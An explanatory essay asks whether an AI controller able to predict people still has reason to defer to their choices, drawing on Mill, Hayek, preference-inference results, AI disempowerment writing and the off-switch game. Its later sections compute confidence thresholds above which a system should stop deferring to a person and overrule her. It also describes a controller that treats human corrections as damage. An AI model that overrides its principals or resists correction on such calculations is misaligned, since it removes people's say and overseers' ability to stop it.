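# Does a controller that can predict or simulate people still have reason to let them choose?

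## What is being asked, and the three kinds of reason

Defenders of individual freedom often point to its results. Free people find out what suits them, work harder at what they have chosen, and notice when those in charge have gone wrong. Political philosophers have long made such arguments about governments. The arguments have returned in writing about artificial intelligence because an AI system might come to hold similar power, with far more information about each person than any government has had. The question is whether they still hold when the party in charge can predict what people would choose, or simulate them choosing it.

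A *controller* is a system, usually an AI, with the power to decide matters for people or to leave the decision to them. It *defers* when it lets the person's actual decision determine what happens. It makes a *prediction* when, without letting the person choose, it estimates what they would choose.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of handing decisions to AI, describes a scenario in which people let a vastly more intelligent system decide what they eat, whom they date, how they vote and what job they do, to escape the fatigue of deciding. A single decision is easier to reason about. Suppose that a system manages Ana's affairs, and an employer in another city offers her a job. The system can accept for her, decline for her, or ask her and defer to her answer. Accepting is worth +10 to her if she would welcome the move and -20 if she would not, while declining is worth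 0. The units are arbitrary and only the proportions matter. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine in this position, can be used to calculate the value of asking, but the kinds of reason for letting her choose need to be distinguished first.

### Reasons to leave the decision with Ana

An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. A *final reason* is a reason to do something for its own sake. The word "final" follows Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value*, which distinguishes final value, the value a thing has as an end, from intrinsic value, which depends only on the thing's internal properties. The political philosopher Ian Carter applies the division between instrumental and final to freedom. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he holds that freedom has value as such and also through the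 other things it brings about or helps to make up, and that both kinds of value matter. If he is right that freedom has value as such, the system has some reason to let Ana decide even when it already has her answer, whereas an instrumental reason may not apply in that case.

The instrumental reasons come in three kinds. The *informational reason* is that people's choices reveal what the controller does not know. A host who doesn't know which guests eat meat can put out one dish with meat and one without, and let them serve themselves. The *motivational reason* is that people who have chosen for themselves put in more effort, learn more or resist less. A mother may have a fair idea which instrument would suit her daughter and still let her pick, because the girl will practise the one she picked. The *error-correction reason* is that people can notice and reverse the controller's mistakes.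 A patient who is allowed to refuse a tablet can catch a mix-up, which protects both her and the nurse.

The host and the nurse both lack knowledge, but the host knows what he lacks and can find out, while the nurse believes she has the right tablet. This difference matters a good deal once prediction improves. As a controller grows more confident in its picture of Ana, it has less use for her choice as information, but its confidence does not show that the picture is right.

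Liberals have also given reasons outside these three kinds. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, collects five reasons for a state to stay neutral, at least to some degree, when its citizens disagree about values. The first is fallibility, meaning that the state's judgements may be mistaken, which is the error-correction reason or close to it. The second is progress, meaning that everyone stands to gain from what individuals discover by trying out different ways of living, which belongs with the informational reason. The third is autonomy, because acting on one's own values is an essential part of a flourishing life. This is a final reason, since it treats choosing as part of the good life and not a means to it. The fourth is reciprocity, the principle that nobody should force on others what they reasonably reject and what he would not accept himself.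 Neither autonomy nor reciprocity depends on the state being ignorant. The fifth, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that even true judgements about value do not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them in practice. This reason is harder to classify, and it would apply even to a controller that never erred. The list does not include the motivational reason, perhaps because it concerns disputes about values and not how to get work done.

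Another of Garnett's examples bears on how much choice the error-correction reason calls for. Someone feels sure that a blue car is the best way for her to travel. She might be wrong, so an alternative is worth having as insurance, and a train protects her better than a red car does. Similarly, if a system moves Ana to the new city and then offers her two flats there, the offer protects her very little if the move was a mistake.

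### A test for instrumental reasons

We can test every instrumental reason the same way, by supposing that the controller has the knowledge or ability it is assumed to lack and seeing how much of the reason remains. The economist Friedrich Hayek applied a version of this test to his own case for liberty in FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), where he granted that there would be little case for liberty if men were omniscient.

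The hard part of applying the test is identifying which lack a reason depends on. The host loses his reason for offering two dishes once he has a list of who eats meat. The mother would keep her reason even if she knew her daughter's talents perfectly, because the girl would still practise less on an instrument somebody else picked. Her reason disappears only if she can get the same practice out of her daughter in some other way. To remove the nurse's reason, we have to assume there are no mistakes that she can't see from her position, which is a much bigger step than assuming she knows one more fact.

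Supposing that a controller has overcome a limitation also doesn't mean predicting that it will. An argument for freedom that rests on the controller's ignorance remains good as long as the ignorance lasts, and whether it will last is an empirical question.

### Four levels of ability

"The controller predicts people well" can mean four things. It can mean that the controller forecasts groups, estimating what share of people of Ana's age and trade would take such an offer. It can mean that the controller predicts individuals, estimating Ana's own answer more accurately than the group figure allows. It can mean that the controller runs an *emulation*, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the processes by which a person decides. An emulation of Ana would weigh the salary against the distance from her friends as she does. Or it can mean that the controller is right more often than Ana about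 whether the move would be good for her.

In chess, researchers can measure both how well a program plays and how often it guesses the move a human made, and the two abilities can differ widely. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a program for guessing human moves that was right about 53% of the time on a set of human games. Stockfish, the strongest engine in the comparison, plays far better than the people in those games but picked their moves only 38 to 40% of the time.

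*Maia-2* predicts each move from the position on the board and the two players' ratings, so it is a group forecast applied to one move at a time. Predicting a single player takes more information. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), published results suggest that an earlier method needed 5,000 games from one player before it improved on the group model. The paper's own method gains more than 2.5 percentage points over the group model with much less data. All these programs learn which move tends to follow which position, and nothing in their training requires them to arrive at that move as a person would, so none of them is an emulation.

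The same neural network design can be trained to predict human moves or to play chess well. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that, when trained on human games, predicted 57.1% of moves, which the paper reports as a record. Another version, trained on games an engine had played against itself, added over 100 Elo rating points to Leela, a leading open-source engine, and helped it to tournament victories over Stockfish. A controller could therefore have both abilities, but it would have to acquire them separately, from different data and with a different measure of success.

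### Why better judgement does not follow from prediction

Ana's job offer has no rules that determine which choice is better, as chess has for moves, so it is hard to get from predicting her choice to judging it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*).

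Armstrong and Mindermann then grant the observer complete knowledge of π, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer. For every possible *R*, there is still some *p* that yields exactly the observed behaviour, because *p* can be a planner that produces π whatever the values are. Any set of values therefore fits the evidence, provided one is free to adjust the account of how the person falls short of them. If an agent knows only π, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

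Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd: that the person wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, that she wants exactly what she does at each moment, or that she wants the reverse and always picks the worst option. The sensible explanation, in which she has ordinary desires and human weaknesses, is more complicated. It is also about as complex as a version in which every desire is reversed. Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that one would call reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as semi-formal.

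Suppose the system predicts with certainty that Ana would turn the job down. On one account, she likes her life where it is and is choosing sensibly. On another, she would flourish in the new city, but a fear of change is holding her back. Both accounts predict the same refusal, but accepting the job is worth -20 on the first and +10 on the second.

The argument leaves open that someone else could sometimes judge better than Ana. People often call one another irrational and often agree about it, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share normative assumptions about what counts as a person's real aim and what counts as a slip. A designer could build such assumptions into a machine, but the machine could not have derived them from observation alone. The theorem concerns behaviour, and an emulation would also expose the workings behind it. Those workings might well make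 one account of Ana more plausible than another, but somebody would still have to decide which of them amount to what she wants and which get in the way of it.

The system might also judge better than Ana without predicting anything about her. If it has learned that the employer is about to go bankrupt, it knows better than she does where the job would lead, but it could simply tell her.

### Two controllers, and what each might preserve

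The controller so far has aimed at Ana's good, but that aim does not by itself keep her options open. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that systems built to carry out what people intend will tend to simplify human goals and make people more predictable, unless designers make protecting agency an explicit objective. An online summary of the paper describes simulations of this process. Simulated people repeatedly choose among four actions that yield equal rewards in the long run, while the value of each action drifts at random. An AI agent identifies the action that is currently best and nudges its value, in one version with a two-hundredth of the force of the random drift. Within 10,000 steps, one action has crowded out the other three, and the people collect more reward than they would have without the AI. The AI agents in these simulations know human values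 perfectly and have no instrumental goals.

The summary calls the simulations relatively trivial, and since the designers put the nudge in by hand, the result is little evidence of how likely a real system is to behave this way. It does show that people can lose options even when a system knows accurately what they value. One reader of the summary objected that humans value having several good options to choose from, so a system that had learned human values would preserve them. That may be right, but it gives a final reason to preserve options and does not affect the instrumental ones.

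The summary also distinguishes feeling in control from being in control. A system might steer Ana so smoothly that she experiences the decision as her own. Her answer would then formally settle the matter, but the system would learn little from it beyond the effects of its own steering.

The other controller has aims unrelated to people. Much of the writing about it asks whether humanity would survive, which is a different question from whether anyone would still get to choose. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, says such an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive. It expects most outcomes in which people survive to be catastrophic as well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,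 considers survival likely. It claims that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no instrumental use for humanity, but that keeping people alive and comfortable would take so few of its resources that even a slight regard for them would be enough. On this view, people would live well but permanently lack any claim to most of the universe's resources.

The essay's conclusion depends on that slight regard, as its author concedes to commenters, and the companion page gives it no weight. Neither piece settles what happens to choices like Ana's. People could be kept alive and healthy but have nearly everything decided for them, like animals in a good zoo. But the essay allows that weaker minds could still make their own decisions in a world run by a superintelligence, so people might lose all say over the far future and still choose where to work. Ana's job offer concerns only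 a say in one's own life, which is separate from both survival and a say in the future of the species.

Ana's +10 and -20 measure what is good for Ana, so a controller with unrelated aims has reason to find out what she wants only where her wants affect those aims, for example through how well she works for it. The motivational and error-correction reasons depend less on good will, since either controller could need effort from people and could gain from having its mistakes caught. But for the controller with unrelated aims, a mistake is anything that sets back those aims, so it might treat a correction that Ana would be glad to make as damage.

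## Whether the knowledge argument for freedom survives a well-informed planner

The knowledge argument for freedom is that people should decide for themselves because nobody else knows enough to decide for them. Its best-known versions come from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. They had in mind governments and planning boards, which could not predict what a particular person would do. Each made several claims, and better prediction weakens some much more than others.

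### Mill on self-knowledge and experiments

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When society overrules someone about his own life, it has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Even when they are true, outsiders may well misapply them to a particular case. Mill's officials have, in effect, only a group forecast to apply to Ana. A controller that predicts Ana individually doesn't have to rely on one, so this part of the argument weakens as individual prediction improves.

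*On Liberty* also compares a life to a coat. A man gets a coat that fits if a tailor makes it to his measure, or if he has a whole warehouse to choose from. Mill meant that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. But the customer needs the warehouse only if nobody can measure him, and a controller that knew Ana well enough might be able to tell which life would suit her.

Mill also wanted people to try different ways of life, which he called experiments of living, so that everyone could see in practice what each was worth. Nobody knows how a new way of life turns out until someone has lived it. Mill expected few of these experiments to improve on established practice, but thought human life would stagnate without those few.

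Mill also considered the objection that people have tried some ways of living, such as drunkenness, since the world began and have always found them harmful, so another trial seems pointless. He replied that society has a person's whole childhood in which to educate him, that it can put up with some inconvenience for the sake of freedom, and that a bad example mostly shows others the damage. He did not claim that another trial would teach anything new about drink, so he evidently did not rest his case for freedom on the value of experiments alone.

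*On Liberty* also argues that people exercise judgement and foresight only when they choose, so a person whom others steer along a good path gets no practice in either. This would be true however much the people steering him knew.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently. He granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts. But the facts are scattered among millions of people, and many concern "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A board would receive such facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, though the decision may depend on those differences.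 The facts also keep changing. Hayek concluded that the decision must be left to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot also needs some information from elsewhere, and prices supply it. A manufacturer who uses tin does not have to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. He uses less because the price has risen. Hayek added in passing that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result. In 1945 he objected that no planner could actually get that information.

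The word "tacit" does not appear in the essay, though later accounts often describe this as an argument about tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. The shipper could state what he knows if somebody asked him in time, and facts of that sort are the easiest for a well-connected system to collect.

### Whether Hayek's next sentence rescues his concession

Hayek conceded in a 1960 essay that there would be "little case for liberty" if men were omniscient and knew even their own future wants. In the next sentence he added that liberty would make complete foresight impossible. If he was right, no planner could be omniscient in this sense while people remained free.

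A planner could gain foresight by first taking away people's liberty. If it allows Ana to work only in her own city, it can forecast where she will work while knowing very little about her. Hayek imagined a whole civilisation restricted in this way, where people may do only what the best available knowledge recommends. Eventually people can predict the consequences of everything anyone does, but the civilisation stops advancing because nothing happens that anyone could learn from.

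The planner in that civilisation can predict what people will do under its control. To show that liberty was unnecessary, it would also need to know what they would have done, and come to want, if it had left them free. The lives it has arranged are poor evidence of that, so it cannot justify its control by how well it predicts people whose options it has already narrowed. To this extent, the second sentence does defend the first.

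This defense of the knowledge argument fails against a controller that leaves people free for now and learns to predict them. Perfect prediction of free people may be impossible, but the controller does not need it. It may have no idea what people will want in a century and still predict Ana's answer to one job offer well enough to act on it.

Hayek argued against granting or withholding freedom case by case. He thought a freedom that one person in a million uses may matter more to society than any freedom that everyone uses. Since nobody can identify the valuable cases beforehand, he concluded that people have to be free in general, even where they seem to use their freedom badly. Better prediction weakens this argument mainly for common choices. A system could learn from thousands of earlier cases how people respond to an ordinary job offer. But the one-in-a-million use of a freedom has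 hardly any precedent, so a system that learns from past behaviour will probably forecast worst in the cases Hayek cared about most.

### Reasons that do not depend on ignorance

The economist David Henderson, in a post for Econlib (2017), thought that Hayek should not have made the concession. Even if everyone knew all our future wants and exactly how we would use our freedom, he argued, without freedom we would still be subject to government force, and a government that knows what we want may not give it to us. Mill made a related point when he wrote that the interest other people take in a man's well-being is usually trifling compared with his own.

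Henderson is right that knowing what someone wants is different from caring about it, and the difference matters most when the controller's aims have nothing to do with people. But Henderson's reply gives Ana a reason to want freedom and doesn't give the controller a reason to grant it. The reply is also weaker against a controller that reliably gives people what they want. The remaining complaint would be about living under a power that could interfere at will, the concern of theories of freedom as non-domination.

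Ian Carter defends freedom differently, arguing in *The independent value of freedom* (1995) that it has value apart from the particular options it contains. Garnett, following Carter, explains that a liberty has *specific* value as the liberty to do some particular thing, such as practising a religion, and *non-specific* value simply as liberty. Suppose the system hides from Ana every job it knows she would refuse. She has lost little or nothing if liberty has only specific value, but she is worse off if it also has non-specific value.

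Whether this argument rests on ignorance of future wants depends on where the non-specific value comes from. It might come from insurance. Ana does not know what she will want in ten years, so she has reason to keep many options open, including some that do not appeal to her now. This is Hayek's argument applied to one person's life, and it rests on ignorance. If the system knew her future wants, it could keep the options she would need and drop the others without reducing her insurance.

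But Carter also values freedom for reasons other than its results. If being free is part of running one's own life, then fully knowing Ana's future wants does not make her freedom less valuable. This version of the argument does not depend on ignorance, but it is harder to establish. Someone who doubts that unused options matter will not be persuaded by their usefulness as insurance, since they have no such use in this example.

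One such doubter, Gianfranco Pellegrino, argues that the value of the actions people are free to do fully explains why freedom matters. On this view, some actions need freedom in order to be valuable, but freedom adds no value of its own. This contradicts Carter's thesis, but it doesn't imply that a well-informed controller should decide for people. An apology is worth little if somebody else compels it, even if the person was about to apologise anyway. A controller that correctly predicts such an action and then imposes it removes the freedom the action needed to be valuable. Pellegrino's view provides a much weaker reason to protect options that nobody would take.

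### Whether AI dissolves the knowledge problem

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, revisit Hayek's 1945 argument and argue that powerful AI removes much of the advantage of the man on the spot. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. They then divide the proceeds roughly according to what each adds. A manager who owns her café could carry on without headquarters, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

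Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The first, λ, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and it is at least 1. The second, α, is the share of her return from working with headquarters that she could still get alone, and it lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out what is the same under both arrangements, her incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more in total if

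λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%.

But if managers cannot pass on what they know, local ownership always produces more. Owning one café then gives headquarters no advantage in dealing with the manager of the other, because each café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. They think AI undoes it by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. The inequality then applies again.

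AI also increases how much headquarters can handle. For *N* cafés of which it can process only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a roughly twelvefold increase in returns from coordination is enough for central ownership to win if headquarters can process ten cafés. If it can process all 100, multiplying returns by about 1.2 is enough. Central ownership could also win with smaller gains in either case.

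Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases are good evidence that a company can do without the discretion of its local managers, but weaker evidence that it can do without the choices of its customers, because customers kept choosing and both systems relied on records of what they did.

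Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that machines may always struggle to learn some things perfectly, including people's preferences, especially unusual ones. They also accept that systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

Goldfarb replies in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI could just as well spread decisions out. Much of the tacit knowledge in a franchise is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. If access to AI is widespread, it could give a restaurant owner forecasting that only a large chain could afford before. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He does not dispute that AI makes knowledge easier to move, but he questions which way it will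 move. His reply is little help to Ana if the controller already has power over her and better tools.

*Context Engineering*, a blog post by cpwalker, defends Hayek more directly. It argues that the knowledge problem survives because someone must still decide what an AI needs to know, even if the AI can process anything. This is a real difficulty for any planner, but it concerns finding and selecting knowledge that somebody already has, and a more capable system might get better at that.

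### Knowledge that does not exist until people choose

In his later essay, Hayek makes an argument that a planner cannot answer by copying what people already know. He wrote that people's goals in a free society are open, and that a new aim may appear among a few individuals and in time become the aim of most. He thought that new ideas come largely from people doing things in new ways, and would dry up if people were free only to think and talk. Until people act, a planning board has no such knowledge to collect. For example, Ana might move to the new city, find that she cares more about sailing than about her trade, and start a business that nobody there had thought of.

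The café model contains a small version of this problem. The manager learned what her neighbourhood likes because she owned the café and so benefited from knowing. If headquarters can copy whatever she learns, it gets the knowledge she already has, but she has less reason to keep learning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation may discourage people from investing in their own skills.

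Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model the same problem for a whole society. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When someone makes the effort to learn about her situation, she also adds a little to the shared knowledge. AI agents that give her personalized recommendations replace that effort, so these additions shrink. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the findings, describes a possible knowledge collapse, in which useful general knowledge gradually disappears. This result is theoretical and depends on AI replacing human learning. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge evidence on the other side, such as AI's help to scientists designing proteins.

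In that model, shared knowledge comes from the effort people put into learning, and they can keep the right to decide without making that effort. If Ana may refuse the system's advice but always follows it without reading it, she adds nothing to what anyone knows. To get new knowledge from her, a controller would have to do more than leave her the final decision, and it might have to withhold some of its advice.

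Mill's appeal to experiments faces a further difficulty, because a controller could run experiments without giving anyone a choice. It could assign a thousand people to move and a thousand to stay, and compare how they fared. It might even learn more this way than from volunteers, since people who choose to move probably differ from those who stay. But it could not assign people to try something it had not thought of. People's invention of new options is therefore harder to replace than their testing of known ones.

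The knowledge argument therefore contains two arguments. The first, which includes Mill's claim about self-knowledge and most of Hayek's 1945 essay, concerns knowledge that somebody already has. It weakens as a controller gets better at collecting facts and predicting individuals. The second concerns knowledge that people create by choosing, such as new aims and new ways of living. Better prediction of familiar choices does little to weaken this argument, because a controller would have to work out what people were going to invent, and in doing so it would make the invention itself.

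Even so, this second argument may not protect everyone. Hayek observed that unfree majorities have benefited from the freedom of minorities, and *On Liberty* says that very few people's experiments improve on custom. Hayek argued that everyone should be free because nobody can tell in advance who will make valuable use of freedom. A controller that could tell, even roughly, might leave the likely inventors free and manage everybody else.

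## Calculating what it is worth to ask a person

A controller has an informational reason to let someone decide if it can learn something from her choice. Deferring to her for this reason is worth however much the controller expects her answer to improve the outcome, minus whatever is lost by asking her. We can use decision theory to calculate this value and how fast it falls as the controller becomes more confident about what she wants.

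### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose one bettor knows only that the champion jockey will ride a certain horse, and another knows this and much more. Each can correctly calculate the horse's probability of winning from what he knows, so Ayer asked why the second bettor's probability should be a better guide to betting.

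Good's answer uses *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. An agent has to choose among several acts *A*ⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses *H*ᵢ is true. Let *u*ᵢⱼ be the utility of act *A*ⱼ if *H*ᵢ is true. If the agent chooses now, the best it can expect is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

Now suppose it can first make a free observation with possible results *E*ₖ. It can then pick the best act for each result, so it expects

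Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

Choosing without looking gives the same sum with the maximum taken on the outside:

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

The maximum moves because an agent that does not look must take the same act whatever the result would have been. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each result, which is never worse than picking one act for all of them and is better unless one act is best for every result.

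In Ana's job offer example, the payoffs are +10, -20 and 0. Suppose she always answers correctly and the system is 90% confident that she would welcome the move.

| Her answer | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (probability 0.9) | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| No (probability 0.1) | 0.1 × (-20) = -2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 0 |

A system that does not ask has to choose one column, and the better column gives 7. If it asks, it can take the better entry in each row, which gives 9, so asking is worth 2.

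Ramsey proved before Good that free knowledge is worth having in expectation, but his note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), was not printed until sixty years after his death. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the theorem also holds for uncertain evidence, such as an answer that Ana gives over a bad telephone line.

The theorem has conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion plainly false as a general claim. The evidence must be free, and collecting it must not affect how well each act would turn out. Asking Ana could do harm if the employer withdrew the offer while the system waited for her answer, or if the question unsettled her in a job she had been content with.

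Good's agent also differs from a controller that defers, because it makes its own decision after hearing the answer, while the controller has to do what Ana says. The difference doesn't matter if her answers are always right.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of when a robot would let a person switch it off. In this model, the person's answer does bind the robot. The robot is considering an action on her behalf and aims only to benefit her. The action has utility *U* for her. She knows *U* but cannot simply write it down, and the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

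The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, it tells the person what it proposes to do, and she either allows the action or switches the robot off. The two share the following payoffs.

| Robot's move | Person switches it off | Person allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In Ana's case, acting means accepting the job for her, switching off means declining it, and waiting means asking her and deferring.

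Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U* to her. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is what it expects from waiting, and the second is what it expects from the better of the other two moves. If Δ is positive, it should wait.

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a rational person, who allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. Then Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. A rational person stops only actions that would have harmed her, so even a very confident robot that acts for her benefit loses nothing by letting her stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem about free information.

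If a robot is certain of *U*, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational (Corollary 1). Suppose the robot is sure that *U* is 10. Acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10π, so Δ = -10(1 − π). This is zero if she is certain to allow the action and negative if there is any chance that she will stop it. A robot that is certain, and right, is therefore no better or worse off for asking a perfectly rational person.

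Between these extremes the incentive shrinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted it for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution. They found that Δ falls to zero as the standard deviation does, and that it also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. With a rational person and a mean of +10, waiting is worth about 0.83 when the standard deviation is 10, about 0.04 when it is 5, and about 0.00002 when it is 2.5.

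### Ana's case if she never errs

Ana's case has only two possible values of *U*, so the algebra is short. Let *p* be the system's confidence that she would welcome the move. If it accepts for her, it expects

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20,

which is better than declining whenever *p* is above two thirds. If it asks and she never errs, she accepts only the job she would welcome, so it expects 10*p*. Above two thirds, the gain from asking is therefore

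10*p* − (30*p* − 20) = 20(1 − *p*).

The gain from asking the person is the chance that the system is wrong multiplied by 20, the loss from a mistake. If *p* is the probability that the system is right, the gain is 2 at *p* = 0.9, 0.2 at 0.99 and 0.02 at 0.999. The gain shrinks in proportion to the chance of error, but it stays above zero as long as the system could be wrong.

Asking usually causes some loss, if only through delay and interruption. Suppose that loss is 0.5. The system should then ask only when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.5, which means when *p* is below 0.975. Above that point, the system can still be expected to make some mistakes that Ana would have prevented, but the expected loss from them is smaller than the loss from asking every time.

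The accuracy at which asking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on what is at stake. If Ana's loss from an unwelcome move were 2,000 instead of 20, and the burden of asking stayed the same, asking would be worthwhile until *p* reached 0.99975. A system could be accurate enough to choose her lunch without asking but far from accurate enough to move her to another city. Anyone claiming that prediction has become good enough to make her choices unnecessary therefore needs to specify which choices they mean.

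### What changes if Ana makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's aim is clear and the toddler can barely judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Adults are better judges of their own affairs, but they misread contracts and make decisions when tired.

Suppose that Ana gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not she would welcome the move. If she would welcome it, she accepts with probability 0.95. If she would not, she still accepts with probability 0.05. When the system defers to her it now expects

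0.95 × 10*p* − 0.05 × 20(1 − *p*) = 10.5*p* − 1.

Subtracting the 30*p* − 20 that it would get by accepting for her leaves a gain of

19 − 19.5*p*,

which reaches zero at *p* = 19/19.5, or about 0.974. Above that, deferring to Ana makes the expected outcome worse even if asking is free.

| Confidence *p* | Gain from deferring if she never errs | Gain if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.45 |
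| 0.95 | 1 | 0.475 |
| 0.975 | 0.5 | -0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | -0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | -0.48 |

If asking also costs 0.5, the limit drops to about 0.949.

The system has to be wrong less than 2.6% of the time before it should overrule someone who is wrong 5% of the time, because its mistakes do more harm. When *p* is high, nearly all of Ana's mistakes are turning down a job she would have liked, which loses 10, while the system's mistakes are moving her against her interests, which loses 20. The system therefore has to make mistakes about half as often as she does. If she errs with probability ε, the system should stop deferring when *p* reaches (2 − 2ε)/(2 − ε). This threshold is about 0.995 if she errs 1% of the time and 0.889 if she errs 20% of the time. If her answers are no better than a coin toss, it is two thirds, and deferring is then no better than deciding for her at any level of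 confidence.

The assumption that Ana errs equally often in both cases is crude. In the off-switch paper, a person is less likely to err when more is at stake. Under that model, if she wrongly refuses the good job 5% of the time, she wrongly accepts the bad one only about 0.3% of the time. This raises the limit only from about 0.974 to 0.976, because the limit depends almost entirely on how often she refuses a job she would have liked.

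Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a method for calculating what asking is worth for any pattern of errors the person might make. They show that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good for the person, the action's average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. The system should accept a job for Ana without asking when the expected loss from her refusing a good job is greater than the expected loss she would prevent by refusing a bad one.

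Keeping the two error rates separate shows that the kind of mistake matters more than how often people make mistakes. Suppose Ana is timid, turning down one good job in five but never accepting a bad one. Deferring to her helps only while *p* is below 20/22, or about 0.91. Suppose instead that she is easily tempted, never turning down a good job but accepting one bad job in five. When *p* is above two thirds, the gain from free asking is then 16(1 − *p*), which stays positive until the system is certain. If the system already expects to accept, a careless yes from Ana does no extra harm, because the system would have accepted anyway. Her mistaken refusals make deferring less valuable, although refusing is also how she would protect herself.

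Good's theorem still holds when Ana errs. Suppose *p* = 0.99 and she says no. The probability that she would welcome the job is still about 0.84, so her answer is probably wrong. A system free to decide after hearing her would accept the job anyway, so her answer would be worth nothing to it but would do no harm. Deferring at that confidence loses 0.31 on average because the system has committed to following a refusal even when it has good reason to doubt it. The two approaches start to differ at the same confidence, 0.974, where a no from Ana stops changing what the system thinks best. Above it, the system has no informational reason to obey her.

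### Where the error rate comes from

All these limits depend on how often Ana errs. To count her errors, a system would have to compare her answers with what is really good for her, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it cannot learn that from her behaviour alone. If it sees Ana refuse many job offers and assumes that she is timid, it will stop deferring to her much sooner, and it may take further refusals as more proof that she is timid.

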